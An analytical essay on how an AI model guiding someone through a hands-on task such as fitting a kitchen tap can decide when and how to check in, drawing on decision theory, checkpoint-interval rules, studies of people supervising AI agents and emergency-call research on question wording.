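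An assistant in a chat has an advantage over the experimenters because it writes the check-in into the instructions. It can put the question at the end of a block, so the person can finish what they are doing before they reply. Iqbal and Horvitz (2010) describe a common argument that people choose better moments for interruption when they look for information themselves than when they rely on alerts. They question this argument because staying informed then takes more effort. A check-in at the end of a block needs no alert, and the person doesn't have to look for it because they reach it as they follow the instructions.

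### Acting, asking or staying silent

Besides staying silent or asking, an assistant can act without asking. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* describes LookOut, a program that estimated from the text of an email the user had opened how likely the user was to want to schedule a meeting. It then chose whether to do nothing, ask if the user wanted help, or fill in an appointment.

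Horvitz gives each outcome a *utility*, a number from 0 to 1 for how good it is for the user. If *p* is now the probability that the user wants the service, then

expected utility of acting = *p* × (utility of a wanted action) + (1 − *p*) × (utility of an unwanted action)

The formulas for asking and for doing nothing have the same form. On a graph with *p* on the horizontal axis, each option is a straight line, and the highest line at any point is the best option. Doing nothing is best when the user probably doesn't want help, and acting is best when they probably do. An unwanted question usually bothers the user less than an unwanted action, while a question before a wanted action only delays it. Asking can therefore be the best option between two threshold probabilities.

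In the tap example, let *p* again be the chance that a valve is leaking. Staying silent means letting the person go straight on to the pipes, asking means making the check-in, and acting means telling the person to close the main stopcock without first asking about the valves. Acting wastes the four minutes of a false alarm if the valves are sound, but no time if one is leaking, because the person would have had to close the stopcock anyway.

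On the earlier figures, if *p* is the chance of a leak, the expected loss is 40*p* minutes for silence, 1.2 + 7.8*p* for asking, and 4 × (1 − *p*) for acting. Silence is best when *p* is below 3.7%, asking is best between 3.7% and about 24%, and acting is best above that. The rule for a single check-in gives only the lower threshold. If the person has already written that the valves are old and one of them won't turn properly, the chance of a leak may be well above 24%, in which case the assistant should tell them to close the stopcock instead of asking how the valves are doing.

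The thresholds depend on the user's circumstances. Horvitz points out that an unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating hard on something else, so the program should be surer before it acts. A user in a hurry loses more if the program fails to help, which lowers the threshold for acting. An assistant in a chat can't see whether someone is concentrating or rushing, but it can often predict this from the step they are on. A person who has just mixed quick-setting filler has no time for questions, so the assistant should ask whether the hole is clean and dry before they open the packet.

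LookOut also learned when to offer help. Users spent longer on long messages before they wanted the calendar, and the program could delay its offer to match. It could use the text of the open email and watch what the user did next. A typical chat assistant has neither kind of evidence about a sink, so it has to estimate *p* from general knowledge and what the person has written. Its wrong guesses can also waste more time. Closing a needless calendar window takes a moment, while a needless trip to the stopcock takes minutes and dealing with a missed leak takes much longer.

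LookOut let users set the two thresholds themselves, a feature that would carry over easily. A person fitting a tap could set them in words, such as "Only stop me for things that could flood the kitchen."

### What developers tell their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is the company's formal framework for model behaviour, according to *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). In the version of 27 October 2025, much of the guidance on when the assistant should ask before acting agrees with the rule above. For long tasks such as booking a trip, "Requiring explicit confirmation for every step would often be impractical". The user and the assistant should instead agree in advance on what the assistant may do, what side effects are acceptable, and when it must pause for approval. If the user's message may contain a mistake, the assistant should lean towards asking before it does anything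 costly. It should avoid trivial clarifying questions.

OpenAI gives particular weight to irreversible actions. Before taking one, the assistant should try to limit the damage from a failure, for instance by making a backup or doing a trial run. In a kitchen, the person can likewise photograph the old pipework before taking it apart and stand the new tap in place before applying sealant. These precautions reduce *L*, so they can make a check-in unnecessary.

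All of this guidance is about things the assistant does itself, such as sending emails or deleting files, so it doesn't cover when to ask about a valve that the person has closed. In a closer example, a developer has told the assistant to guide a student through a maths problem one step at a time, and the model answer ends by asking whether the student has any idea how to write the equation. But the student does that work in the conversation, where the assistant can see it, and the developer asked for the step-by-step format.

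OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe two later updates to the document. The first, in December 2025, was mostly about teenagers. The second, in August 2026, added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". Neither summary mentions a change to the guidance on asking.

The same release notes show a preference for fewer turns. In March 2026, OpenAI promoted GPT-5.4 Thinking partly for needing "less back and forth", and it updated GPT-5.3 Instant to cut teaser phrases such as "If you want…". Most users will probably welcome both changes. But a teaser such as "If you want, I can tell you more" and a check-in such as "Tell me whether the water stops" both invite another turn. If OpenAI's training rewards short conversations without distinguishing between the two, the useful check-in could disappear along with the teaser.

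Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, takes a similar line. On long autonomous tasks, Anthropic wants Claude to avoid the delay of waiting for a human where it reasonably can. A pause for confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay just before a potentially destructive action. The same reasoning applies to the worktop, where the check has to come before the cut. But here too the guidance concerns Claude's own actions.

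Guidance for agents needs some adjustment before it fits offline work. An agent that pauses for approval stops working, and the user can often inspect what it has done so far. An assistant helping someone work on a tap can only ask the person to stop, and it relies on their report to know what has happened. An agent's question interrupts whatever else the user was doing, while the assistant's check-in interrupts the job itself, perhaps with a pipe half disconnected.

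### Arguments for asking less

People who ask how to fit a tap want to fit it themselves. They may feel supervised if the assistant keeps asking for reports, and adults are entitled to take risks with their own kitchens. These are good reasons to let the person choose between getting all the steps at once and getting them with two stops to check in. The assistant can say what each stop is for. The case for leaving the choice to them is weaker if a leak could come through a neighbour's ceiling, because the neighbour hasn't agreed to the risk.

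Competent people may also find the questions insulting. A plumber does not need to be asked "Did you turn it clockwise?", and under the rule the question is not worth the interruption, since *p* is low for someone who has done the job many times. But skill lowers the chance of some problems more than others. A plumber is unlikely to turn the wrong valve, although an old valve can still fail. With an experienced person, the assistant should drop questions about technique first and keep those about the condition of the house.

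The most serious objection is that frequent questions make people stop paying attention to them. OpenAI warns in the *Model Spec* that repeated confirmations of trivial actions could teach users to approve everything automatically. If the same happened with check-ins, a trivial question would waste more than the minute it takes to answer, because it would also make later, important questions less useful. Suppose a string of easy questions lowered the chance that the report reveals a leaking valve from 80% to 50%. At *p* = 5%, the check-in on the valves would then lose 0.2 minutes on average instead of gaining 0.4.

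In a preliminary study by Zhou and colleagues, one of eight people who supervised AI agents said they would rather take over the whole job than look at each thing the agent did. A person fitting a tap is already doing the whole job, so they are more likely to stop replying, or to ask for the whole list and leave.

### Arguments for asking more

The assistant can't always rely on the person to write back when something seems wrong, because people often don't realise that they have misunderstood, as the listeners in the Mandarin experiment showed. They may also not know when to look. One of the agents that Zhou and colleagues tested let people take control at any time, but six of the eight participants said they were still unsure when to check. A beginner at plumbing may need the assistant to point out that the moment to check is before disconnecting the pipes, which an experienced plumber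 would already know.

After trying both, 39 of 48 participants in the main experiment by Zhou and colleagues preferred checks during the task to a single check at the end. This is better evidence for intermediate checks than for check-ins with someone working under a sink, because the participants could inspect the agent's work on a screen, had no job of their own to put down, and were watching an agent that made planned mistakes. In the preliminary study, people were content with fewer checks when the agent was accurate, as the rule would predict for a low *p*.

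*Before You Continue* also showed that current models tend to ask few questions, so a developer who wants better help with offline work should probably begin by getting them to ask more. But encouraging questions in general could lead models to ask more about crooked taps as well as about valves.

The assistant should not ask whenever it is in doubt, even though a needless question wastes only one minute and a missed leak wastes 40. The rule already accounts for the 40 minutes, multiplied by the chance that there is a leak to find. An assistant that asked after each of the first 17 steps would take 17 minutes of the person's time. To justify that, the questions together would have to prevent an average of 17 minutes of loss per job, including jobs in which nothing goes wrong.

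## How should checkpoints be spaced through a long task?

In a long task, the value of each checkpoint depends on where the others are. A check made two steps after the person last confirmed their work can catch only mistakes from those two steps, but after ten steps without confirmation, all of that work may rest on a mistake.

### Equal steps

Suppose every step is equally likely to go wrong and takes equally long to redo. Let

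- *n* be the number of steps between checks,
- *q* be the chance that a step goes wrong,
- *r* be the redo cost of one step, in minutes, and
- *c* be the interruption cost of one check, also in minutes.

Suppose too that an error stays hidden until the next check and spoils every step after it. The person then has to redo the faulty step and everything that followed. That means one step if the error was in the last step of the block and *n* steps if it was in the first, or (*n* + 1)/2 on average. The expected cost per step is therefore about

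*c*/*n* + *q·r*·(*n* + 1)/2

The first part shrinks as the checks get further apart, and the second part grows. Their sum is smallest when

*n* = √(2*c*/(*q·r*))

Suppose a check takes two minutes, one to answer and one to dry hands, find the phone and pick up the work again. If each step has a 4% chance of going wrong and takes three minutes to redo, the number of steps between checks, *n*, is √(4/0.12), or about 6. For someone who gets only 1% of steps wrong, *n* is about 12. Because of the square root, making a quarter as many errors only doubles the gap between checks.

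For an 18-step job with a 4% error rate, the formula gives these totals:

| Steps between checks | Checks | Minutes spent on checks | Expected minutes of redoing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 36 | 2.2 | 38.2 |
| 3 | 6 | 12 | 4.3 | 16.3 |
| 6 | 3 | 6 | 7.6 | 13.6 |
| 9 | 2 | 4 | 10.8 | 14.8 |
| 18 | 1 | 2 | 20.5 | 22.5 |

Checking after every step is by far the worst choice here, but the total times for gaps of six and nine steps differ by little more than a minute. An assistant can therefore move a check by a few steps to a more sensible place without adding much time.

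The formula works only when errors are rare enough that a block seldom contains two. In the last row, the chance of at least one error is 52%. The formula counts two errors in the same block as two separate repairs, although the person would go back only once, to the earlier one. It also leaves out the chance that a repeated step goes wrong again.

It fails in a different way when an error doesn't spoil later steps, as with the crooked tap. An earlier check then saves nothing.

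Sometimes one error ruins the whole block, as when a person has to scrape off a line of sealant and start again. The average redo is then *n* steps instead of about half as many, and the best gap becomes √(*c*/(*q·r*)), or about 4 steps in the example. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo et al., 2026) derives a law of this kind for AI agents and tests it on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The model worked through chains of 16 calculations and got about 5% of them wrong. When a check took as much work as one calculation, checking every 4 steps kept the total work lowest. When a check took 4 or 16 times as much work, the best intervals were 8 and 16 steps, as the law had predicted. The check was a program that never made a mistake, but a person reporting on plumbing can make mistakes.

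The same paper points out that grouping steps has no advantage if the time for a check grows in proportion to the number of steps it covers. Inspecting six joints takes about six times as long as inspecting one, whether the person does it all at once or in six stops. Waiting saves only the fixed time that each stop adds, such as the time spent drying hands and finding the phone, so only that time belongs in *c*.

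### Young's rule

Computer engineers face a similar problem. A long computation may crash, so the machine saves its state from time to time, and after a crash it restarts from the last save. Saving too often wastes time, and saving too rarely means repeating more work. In 1974, John Young showed that the best interval is

√(2 × time to save × average time between failures)

*Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (Saxena, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2024) calculates the time lost per failure as the time spent on all saves since the last failure, plus half an interval of lost work on average, plus the time to restart. A system that fails once an hour and takes one second to save should save about every 1.4 minutes.

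The rule for equal steps is Young's rule in different units. With three-minute steps and a 4% error rate, the person makes one mistake every 75 minutes of work on average. Young's rule then gives an interval between checkpoints of √(2 × 2 × 75) = 17.3 minutes, or 5.8 steps.

*On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (2013) explains that, at the best interval, the time spent saving checkpoints roughly equals the time lost to errors. A developer could compare these two times without knowing the error rate. For example, if users of a tap guide spend far more time answering check-ins than redoing work, the guide probably asks too often.

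*A Scalable and Extensible Checkpointing Scheme for Massively Parallel Simulations* (2017) recommends using the rule only as a starting point for testing different intervals. The rule assumes that the time between failures is long compared with the time a save takes, and that neither the failure rate nor the saving time changes during the job. A person working under a sink gets tired, learns, and moves from easy steps to hard ones, so their rate of mistakes is unlikely to stay constant.

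Redoing work may also take less time than doing it the first time. *RippleCP* (Akewar and Ranjan, 2026) measured this by making a coding agent recover from the same failure with and without a particular save. The first save shortened recovery by 100 seconds on average. A second save, one step later, protected 42 seconds of work but did not measurably shorten recovery. The tasks had only three or four steps, with most of the work in the first, so the results are weak evidence about longer jobs. But a person who has fitted a hose once will probably also be quicker the second time, so *r* should be the time to repeat a step, including any undoing, rather than the time it originally took.

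Everyone also notices a crash at once, unlike a bad joint. The engineers disagree about the spacing when errors take a while to show. Saxena and colleagues calculate that if the delay is longer than the usual interval, the interval should be made slightly longer than the delay. *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* finds that Young's rule still holds if errors are rare, since the delay adds about the same loss however far apart the saves are. For check-ins, it matters more that the assistant waits until a fault can show, because an earlier question will miss it. If a joint takes five minutes to start dripping, the assistant should ask after five minutes.

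### Unequal steps

In most jobs, some steps are riskier or slower to redo than others. Zhou and colleagues built a model that accounts for this, for AI agents that carry out long computer tasks while a person supervises.

They first watched eight people supervise three existing agents on five tasks, including booking travel, editing an image and playing a cooking game. People usually went through the same four stages:

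1. **Confirm.** They compared the agent's result with what they had wanted.
2. **Diagnose.** If it looked wrong, they went back to the beginning and looked through the steps until they found the first bad one.
3. **Correct.** They told the agent how to fix that step.
4. **Redo.** The agent repeated the work from that step onwards.

People confirmed the result in all 40 runs, went on to diagnosis in 35, and made a correction in 33. In five runs they missed an error, and in three of those they had expected the agent to correct its own mistake later. Two people who knew the cooking game well skipped straight to the places where errors were likely. In two runs, the person fixed a small mistake in a document themselves instead of making the agent redo it.

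The model describes the usual pattern under four assumptions: a result is clearly right or wrong, the user doesn't know the task well enough to skip steps when diagnosing an error, errors spread to later steps, and once the user has confirmed a step, everything up to that point is correct.

Let *i* be the last step the user has confirmed, and *j* the step after which they will next check. The expected time to finish the task from *i* is

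*T*(*i*, *j*) = confirm(*j*) + P(no error) × *V*(*j*) + Σ P(first error at *m*) × [diagnose(*i* + 1 to *m*) + correct(*m*) + redo(*m* to *j*) + *V*(*m* − 1)]

The sum runs over every step *m* from *i* + 1 to *j*. *V*(*j*) is the expected time to finish from step *j* if all later checks are in the best places, so *V*(*i*) is the smallest value of *T*(*i*, *j*) over all choices of *j*.

If there is no error, the user only has to confirm the work and carries on from *j*. If the first error is at *m*, they inspect the steps up to *m*, explain the correction, and wait while the agent repeats *m* to *j*. They can then be sure of only the steps before *m*, so the last term is *V*(*m* − 1). The chance of no error is the product of all the steps' success rates. The chance that the first error is at *m* is the product of the success rates before *m*, multiplied by the failure rate of *m*. If three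 steps succeed 70%, 70% and 90% of the time, the chance that the first error is in the third is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.1, or 4.9%.

*V* depends on later values of *V*, so Zhou and colleagues work backwards using *dynamic programming*, which solves the smallest part of a problem first and reuses the answer in the larger parts. The user always checks the finished result, so the program starts there and stores the best next check for each step as it works back to the beginning.

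Their example has five steps with success rates of 70%, 70%, 90%, 85% and 85%. Confirming, diagnosing a step and redoing a step each take one unit of time, and the calculation leaves out the time for explaining corrections. From step 4, the only option is to check after step 5. That takes one unit, plus a 15% chance of two more units and a return to step 4, or about 1.5 units on average. From step 3, checking after step 4 takes about 3 units in all, while going straight to step 5 takes about 2.4, so the program skips the check after step 4.

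Zhou and colleagues report that the best next check from step 1 is after step 2, from step 2 is after step 3, and from step 3 is after step 5. This places the checks closer together near the unreliable early steps. However, the printed formula doesn't reproduce the stop after step 3. From step 2, it gives about 3.7 units with that stop and 3.2 without it. The example shows how the method works, but a developer should recalculate the schedule before using it.

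Their simulations of a 16-step task are consistent with the square-root rule. If each step succeeds 70% of the time or less, the model checks after nearly every step. At 99%, it checks only once, at the end. When four steps in the middle are much less reliable than the rest, the checks cluster around them.

### The experiment with 48 people

Zhou and colleagues then compared their schedule with a single check at the end. The 48 participants supervised a simulated agent on three kinds of task: 8-step shopping, 12-step image editing and a 16-step cooking game. Each person did every kind of task with both schedules, and the planned error came at the same point in both versions. When they found the error, the agent redid the work from the error onward.

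| | Result with intermediate checks |
|---|---|
| Average time, all tasks | 228.9 seconds, down from 264.7 (−13.54%) |
| Shopping | −17.4% |
| Image editing | −7.5% |
| Cooking game | −15.6% |
| Error early in the task | about −29% |
| Error in the middle | about −2% |
| Error late in the task | +4.5% |

People spent more time in total on the intermediate checks, but they spent 22% less time redoing work and 17% less on diagnosis. Each check was also 38% quicker because people had fewer steps to review. The intermediate checks were preferred by 81% of people, and 77% disagreed that the checks disrupted their flow.

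Nearly all of the benefit of the checkpoints came from catching early errors, which spoil the most work if they go unnoticed until a final check. This suggests that an assistant should usually make its first check on a long task fairly soon, even if it then leaves longer gaps.

The average saving is probably less than 13.54%, because every run in that comparison contained an error. At the success rates in the study, about a third of runs would have contained none, and extra checks in those runs only take time. Agents in 2026 also make fewer mistakes on tasks like these than the agents whose success rates the study used. Their users therefore need fewer checks, but beginners at plumbing have not improved in the same way.

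The experiment compared this schedule only with a check at the end, so it also doesn't show that people do better with it than with evenly spaced checks. In simulations, the model did slightly better than the best of many random schedules. This supports the calculation, though an assistant with only rough guesses about each step may gain little from it over the square-root rule.

### When the person does the work

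In the study, a person checked an agent's work. With the tap, the assistant checks the person's work through what they report, which changes four parts of the model.

**People may notice errors without a check-in.** The agent in the experiment carried on after its mistake, but a person whose new hose is too short will see that it doesn't reach. Only errors that the person would miss without a check-in should count towards *q*. If people notice a quarter of their mistakes straight away, the best gap in the earlier example grows from 6 steps to about 7. If they notice three quarters, the gap doubles to 12.

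How many of their own errors people notice depends on the task. In *Awareness of Performance on a Functional Cognitive Performance-Based Assessment*, Arora, Frantz and Toglia (2021) asked 324 healthy adults to enter ten appointments in a calendar while following several rules. Those who made errors noticed between 22% and 29% of them on average, depending on age group. Participants thought they had entered about nine appointments correctly, but the actual averages ranged from 6.9 to 8.1. An appointment in the wrong box gives no sign that anything is wrong, unlike a loose pipe joint that is spraying water.

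In *HoloAssist*, Wang, Kwon and colleagues (2023) recorded people assembling furniture and setting up machines while an instructor watched through a headset camera. The mistakes most often corrected immediately included errors in inserting a screw and placing a tray. Those corrected later, sometimes by the person doing the task, included dropping a screw or a spanner. People can tell for themselves that they have dropped a screw, so an assistant should save its check-ins for mistakes that a person could think were correct steps.

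People who already have the instructions may also need less help between steps. In *FLUID*, Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied some of these recordings alongside others in which people had a recipe in advance and worked at their own pace. With a recipe, 12.9% of finished steps needed the instructor to say something, compared with 65.9% when people relied on the instructor for each step. Much of the difference must come from instructors having to give the next step, and all the instructors could see the work. The figures therefore don't give a spacing for check-ins, but they support sending steps in blocks to someone who can follow them.

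**Reports can be wrong**, but the model treats everything before a confirmed step as correct. In *Human-in-the-loop error detection in an object organization task with a social robot*, people checked a robot's record of where objects were. In 7 of the 31 cases where they correctly identified errors, they told the robot its record was right and mentioned the error only afterwards, in a questionnaire. If a user says "all good" after step 10 and water appears at step 16, the assistant can't safely rule out a mistake in the first ten steps.

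Unreliable reports are a reason to check slightly more often, as long as each report has an independent chance of revealing a fault. If each report misses a fifth of faults, the best gap between checks in the example falls from 6 steps to 5.

**Materials run out.** An agent can refill a shopping cart any number of times, but a person may have only one spare washer and half a tube of sealant. Repeating a step once might take three minutes, and repeating it again might take an hour because the person has to go to the shop. *r* therefore jumps when the person is about to use the last of something, so the assistant should check just before that point. *RegulAR* (2026), which describes an augmented-reality assistant for procedures, likewise notes that the right recovery may depend on the materials and time available. Its users especially valued warnings about errors that threatened later steps,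 but didn't want the same response to every deviation.

**Late diagnosis relies on memory.** Participants in the experiment could click on any past step and see what the agent's screen had looked like. But a person with a leaking tap has to remember whether they put the washer in before the nut, because the nut now hides the washer. Each extra step before a check makes diagnosis harder, which is a reason to check more often around parts that later steps will hide. The assistant can instead ask the person to photograph those parts as they go and send the photographs only if something goes wrong, which keeps the interruption short.

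### A schedule for the tap

Suppose the person is a beginner in a flat with a neighbour below. With a 4% error rate, even spacing puts checks after steps 6, 12 and 18. The first comes too late, since the person disconnects the pipes in step 5, and the last comes after the water is back on. The assistant can use even spacing to decide roughly how many checks to make, then move each one to the nearest place where it would be more useful.

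| Steps | Work | Check at the end of the block | Reason for the place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Clear the cabinet, set out the tools, close the valves, open the old tap | Check-in: "Has the water stopped completely?" | The next step opens the pipes |
| 5–10 | Disconnect the pipes, remove the old tap, clean the hole, attach the hoses to the new tap, stand it in place without sealant | Check-in: "Does the handle clear the wall, and do both hoses reach the valves?" | Sealant and a tight nut would make changes much slower |
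| 11–15 | Seal and fix the tap, connect both hoses, tighten the joints | Check-in: "Is each hose on the right valve, and are both joints tight?" | The next step lets the water back in |
| 16–18 | Open the valves slowly, run the tap, dry the joints and wait five minutes | Self-check: press a tissue against each joint and write back if it comes away wet | A slow leak needs time to show |

Step 10 is also a good place to stop because the person has finished one part of the job. The old tap is out, the new one is in position, and nothing is half tightened.

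Natural waits are good times to check because the person's hands are free and an interruption disrupts less. If a check takes half a minute during a wait instead of two, the square-root rule allows checks twice as close together. When the sealant has to cure before the person uses the sink, the instructions can include a check: "Tomorrow, before you use the sink, press the edge of the sealant and tell me if it's still soft."

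With the equal-step figures, this schedule takes about 14.2 minutes, compared with 13.6 for even spacing. That difference is tiny compared with the consequences of disconnecting a live pipe. If the new tap also needs a wider hole, the assistant should check again just before the user cuts it, however recent the last check was.

An experienced person in a ground-floor kitchen needs fewer stops. With a 1% error rate, evenly spaced checks would be 12 steps apart, so the assistant could turn the checks after steps 4 and 10 into self-checks and keep only the check-in before the water goes back on. The person could then do the first 15 steps without replying.

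### Changing the schedule as reports arrive

If the assistant sends the job in blocks, it can choose the length of the next block after each report. Zhou and colleagues suggest updating the success rate by starting with an estimate, adding each step's success or failure to a running count, and recalculating.

Suppose the assistant starts with an estimated error rate of 4% and gives that estimate the weight of 25 earlier steps, one of which failed. If the next six steps go well, the count becomes one failure in 31 steps, or 3.2%, and the best gap between checkpoints rises only from 5.8 to 6.4 steps. If one of the six goes wrong, the rate rises to 6.5% and the best gap falls to 4.5 steps. Even after six good steps, the person would need about 70 more, or nearly four whole taps, to bring the rate down to 1% and the best gap up to 12 steps.

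If the starting estimate had the weight of only five steps, the assistant would revise it faster. Six good steps would stretch the gap between checks to about 9 steps, and one error among the six would cut it to between 3 and 4. Zhou and colleagues leave open how much weight the first estimate should have. For an 18-step job, it seems sensible to let one bad report shorten the next block noticeably, but not to drop checks because the first few easy steps went well.

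The assistant should also consider what kind of report it has received. "Done" after a block of six steps is weak evidence that all six went right. A photograph of both hoses on the correct valves is much stronger evidence about those two steps. If a valve leaks because it is old, the assistant learns something about the valves in this house but little about the person's skill. If the person has confused the hot and cold pipes, they may misread the next instruction too, so a shorter block with clearer names for the parts would help.

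One participant in the experiment compared the agent to a new employee, whose intermediate work they would want to see until it had been right several times. The comparison works for routine steps, but a good record doesn't make a flood less damaging. Zhou and colleagues propose that future versions of their model require checkpoints for high-stakes actions, whatever the estimated accuracy. For the tap, the checks before opening the pipes and before turning the water back on should stay even if every earlier report was good. A self-check may be enough when a leak could do little harm.

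## What should the assistant ask, and how far can it trust the answer?

So far, the check-in after step 4 of the tap job has been "Has the water stopped?" This is short and easy to answer, but a person can honestly say "yes" while a slow drip is still getting past a valve, or without having opened the tap. A better-worded question would get more information from the same interruption.

### Five ways to ask about the valves

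| Request | What the person has to do | What a good answer leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| "Done?" | Remember closing the valves | Whether they were the right valves, and whether they seal |
| "Did it work?" | Decide what counts as working | Whether the person opened the tap to find out |
| "What happens when you open the tap?" | Look and describe | Anything the person saw but left out |
| "Wait a minute, then count the drips for 30 seconds. How many?" | Look and count | Very little about these valves |
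| "If water still runs after a minute, stop and tell me." | Look, and write only if there is a problem | Whether silence means no water or no test |

If the assistant asks "Done?", the person can say "yes" as soon as they have turned two handles, even if one was the wrong handle, such as the dishwasher's. "Did it work?" is a question about the result, but a beginner may think it means "Did the handles turn?"

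To answer "What happens when you open the tap?", the person has to open it and describe the result rather than just say "yes". The description may include something the assistant didn't think to ask about. For example, "Only the hot side is running" points to one valve. The drawback is that the person has to type a longer reply, which is harder with wet hands.

A number leaves even less room for interpretation, but the assistant has to know beforehand which numbers are acceptable. Here the answer should be zero once the pipe has drained, so the person waits a minute before counting.

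With the stop condition, the person checks the valves and reports back only if something is wrong. Where the assistant needs an answer even if nothing is wrong, as in the flat with a downstairs neighbour, it could write: "Open the old tap and wait a minute. If anything is still coming out, leave the pipes alone. Either way, tell me what you see."

No experiment seems to have compared these requests in home repairs. The nearest evidence comes from emergency calls, in which a call-taker who cannot see the patient has to find out from an untrained caller whether the patient is breathing. The stakes in these calls are far higher than in a kitchen, and the two people can talk continuously.

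### Why "yes" is weak evidence

Ambulance call-takers in England begin with quick yes-or-no questions about whether the patient is breathing and awake. Kirby, Voss and colleagues (2024) examined 38 of these openings in *A conversation analytical study of call openings in Emergency Medical Service calls*. All the patients were alive when the call began and went into cardiac arrest before reaching hospital.

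One caller answered the breathing question with "no", then said "yeah" when the call-taker checked. When asked again, the caller admitted to not knowing, because the patient was inside a pub and the caller was outside. Another caller answered "yes well" and began to explain that the woman had been ill in bed all week and had just fallen off the toilet. The call-taker treated this as a plain "yes" and asked whether she was awake. Kirby and colleagues point out that "well" can signal that the answer isn't straightforward, and the script may never come back to breathing.

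These calls show two ways that relying on a "yes" can go wrong: the person may not have looked, and the listener may drop the part of the answer that matters. They can't show how often this happens, since Kirby and colleagues picked some of them because the triage may have gone wrong, and chose the extracts to illustrate problems.

*‘Primary care sensitive’ situations that result in an ambulance attendance* explains that researchers who study such calls distinguish what a caller has observed from what the caller knows only indirectly. A person who says "The valves are off" may likewise have watched the tap run dry, remember turning the handles, or be repeating what their partner called from the next room. The assistant can remove most of the doubt by asking for something that requires a fresh look.

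The wording of a question can also make one answer easier to give. Stivers and Tate (2022), in *The Role of Health Care Communication in Treatment Outcomes*, describe how doctors ask about serious problems the patient hasn't mentioned in a way that makes "no" the expected answer, as in "You're not coughing up blood, right?" They tend to phrase questions about likely symptoms so that the expected answer is "yes", as in "Does your throat hurt?" An assistant that writes "So the water's off now?" also shows which answer it expects, and agreeing is the quickest way for the person to get on with the job.

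People don't always go along with the expected answer. In one of Stivers and Tate's examples, a doctor asked whether a boy was coughing a lot, and the parent replied, "Not a lot but it sounds deep." That parent already had a worry and used the question to raise it, but someone who doesn't suspect a problem with the valve has no reason to say more than "yes".

People often don't suspect a problem when they should. In a study of emergency departments, researchers interviewed 140 patients or carers about the diagnosis, the treatment, the care needed at home and the reasons to come back (Medical Xpress, 2008). About half of the patients had not fully understood two or more of the things staff had told them, and only 20% of those with a gap in their understanding realised it. The other 80% would have sincerely answered "yes" if asked "Is everything clear?"

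Even someone looking at the problem can give a misleading "yes". Up to 45% of people in cardiac arrest still gasp at the time of the emergency call, and a layperson can easily mistake this gasping, called agonal breathing, for normal breathing. *Telephone-assisted CPR*, a literature review, reports that dispatchers gave resuscitation instructions in over 92% of cases when the patient wasn't breathing at all, but in only 23% of cases with agonal breathing. One study in the review traced more than half of the missed arrests to poor assessment of breathing.

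Even an honest, careful caller may say that a gasping patient is breathing, because the word "breathing" covers both the harmless case and the deadly one. Asking whether the patient is breathing therefore can't distinguish between them. The word "stopped" has the same problem in the sink example.

### Asking for something the person can observe

In 2012, Paris Fire Brigade dispatchers began checking breathing by having the caller put a hand on the patient's belly. Derkenne, Jost and colleagues (2020), in *Improving emergency call detection of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrests*, compared four 15-day samples of calls from 2012 to 2018. Over that period, the share of detectable arrests that dispatchers recognised rose from 54% to 93%, and the share in which they got resuscitation started by telephone rose from 51% to 84%.

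The results can't be attributed to the belly test alone, because it was the centre of a broader programme and the study had no control group. After statistical adjustment, the odds of recognising an arrest were 89 times as high in calls that used the test, but dispatchers may have been more likely to use it when they already suspected an arrest. Recognition also took longer than international guidelines recommend, so the more specific test may slow recognition.

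Still, an improvement this large makes the approach worth copying. The dispatcher asks the caller to do something simple that has a different result in the good case than in the bad one. Opening the old tap and watching it for a minute is the same kind of test for the valves.

A good request can also ask for something that the person could hardly supply without doing the step. Farquharson, Johnston and colleagues (2026), in *What factors delay initiation of bystander CPR in out-of-hospital cardiac arrest?*, analysed 200 calls in which Scottish call-handlers gave instructions for resuscitation. Someone began it in 188 of them, and the researchers recorded how the call-handler knew:

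| Evidence that resuscitation had begun | Calls |
|---|---|
| The caller said so | 87 |
| The caller counted aloud, with audible effort | 49 |
| The compressions were audible | 25 |
| The caller counted aloud | 14 |
| The call-handler assumed it | 8 |
| The patient responded | 5 |

So in nearly half of the calls, the evidence was the caller's word. A mistaken caller can say "I'm doing it" more easily than they can count aloud with audible effort, and counting adds almost no work. A typed chat has no sound, but the assistant can ask a question that the person has to look in the right place to answer, such as which valve the hose with the red mark is on.

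Numbers help most when the person can count them or read them off something, and less when the person has to estimate them. Resuscitation guidelines call for pressing the chest at least 50 millimetres deep, and *Cognitive limitations in depth estimation for dispatcher-assisted cardiopulmonary resuscitation* notes that laypeople often miss this target when given it as a figure.

Repeating the number or saying it more forcefully may not help either. *Interventions to improve the quality of bystander cardiopulmonary resuscitation*, a systematic review, includes a trial in which people practised on a manikin after being told to push down firmly 5 centimetres. They averaged 4.3 centimetres. Those who heard the instruction repeated every 20 seconds averaged 3.2, those given a more insistent wording averaged 2.0, and those given the insistent wording repeatedly averaged 2.2. Each group had eight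 people, so the ranking is unreliable, but no group reached the target on average.

Other changes of wording can work. In *Potential to enhance telephone cardiopulmonary resuscitation with improved instructions*, also a manikin study, revised instructions raised the average compression depth from 46.7 to 53.1 millimetres. For the tap, the assistant should ask whether a pound coin slides into the gap rather than whether the gap is "about 3 millimetres".

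Someone who writes a printed manual gets no reply from readers, so the manual has to tell them how to check their own work. After a risky step, it should describe what they will see if the step has worked, what they will see if it hasn't, and what to do in that case. An assistant should write its self-checks the same way and describe failure as concretely as success, for example, "A drip every few seconds means that one of the valves is leaking."

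In a check-in, though, stating the expected result can bias the answer. A person asked "The water should stop within a minute. Did it?" knows which answer will let them carry on. If the assistant will judge the result, it should ask what the person observed before explaining what it means. But a person who has to judge alone needs the expected result in advance.

### Several questions in one message

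*Barriers and opportunities in assessing calls to emergency medical communication centre* describes calls in which a nurse asked more than one question in a sentence. The caller answered only one, and the nurse didn't follow up. The answer may have been accurate, but the nurse still lacked some of the information they needed.

One check-in in the schedule for the tap combines two questions: "Is each hose on the right valve, and are both joints tight?" If the person answers "yes", they may be thinking only of the joints, because they have just put down the spanner. A general question such as "All good?" is worse, because the person decides how much of the job "all" covers.

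Making a separate stop for each question would avoid the ambiguity but interrupt the person twice. It is better to keep one stop and number the questions, choosing ones that a single word can't answer:

1. Which valve is the hose with the red mark on?
2. Try to turn each nut with your fingers. Does either of them move?

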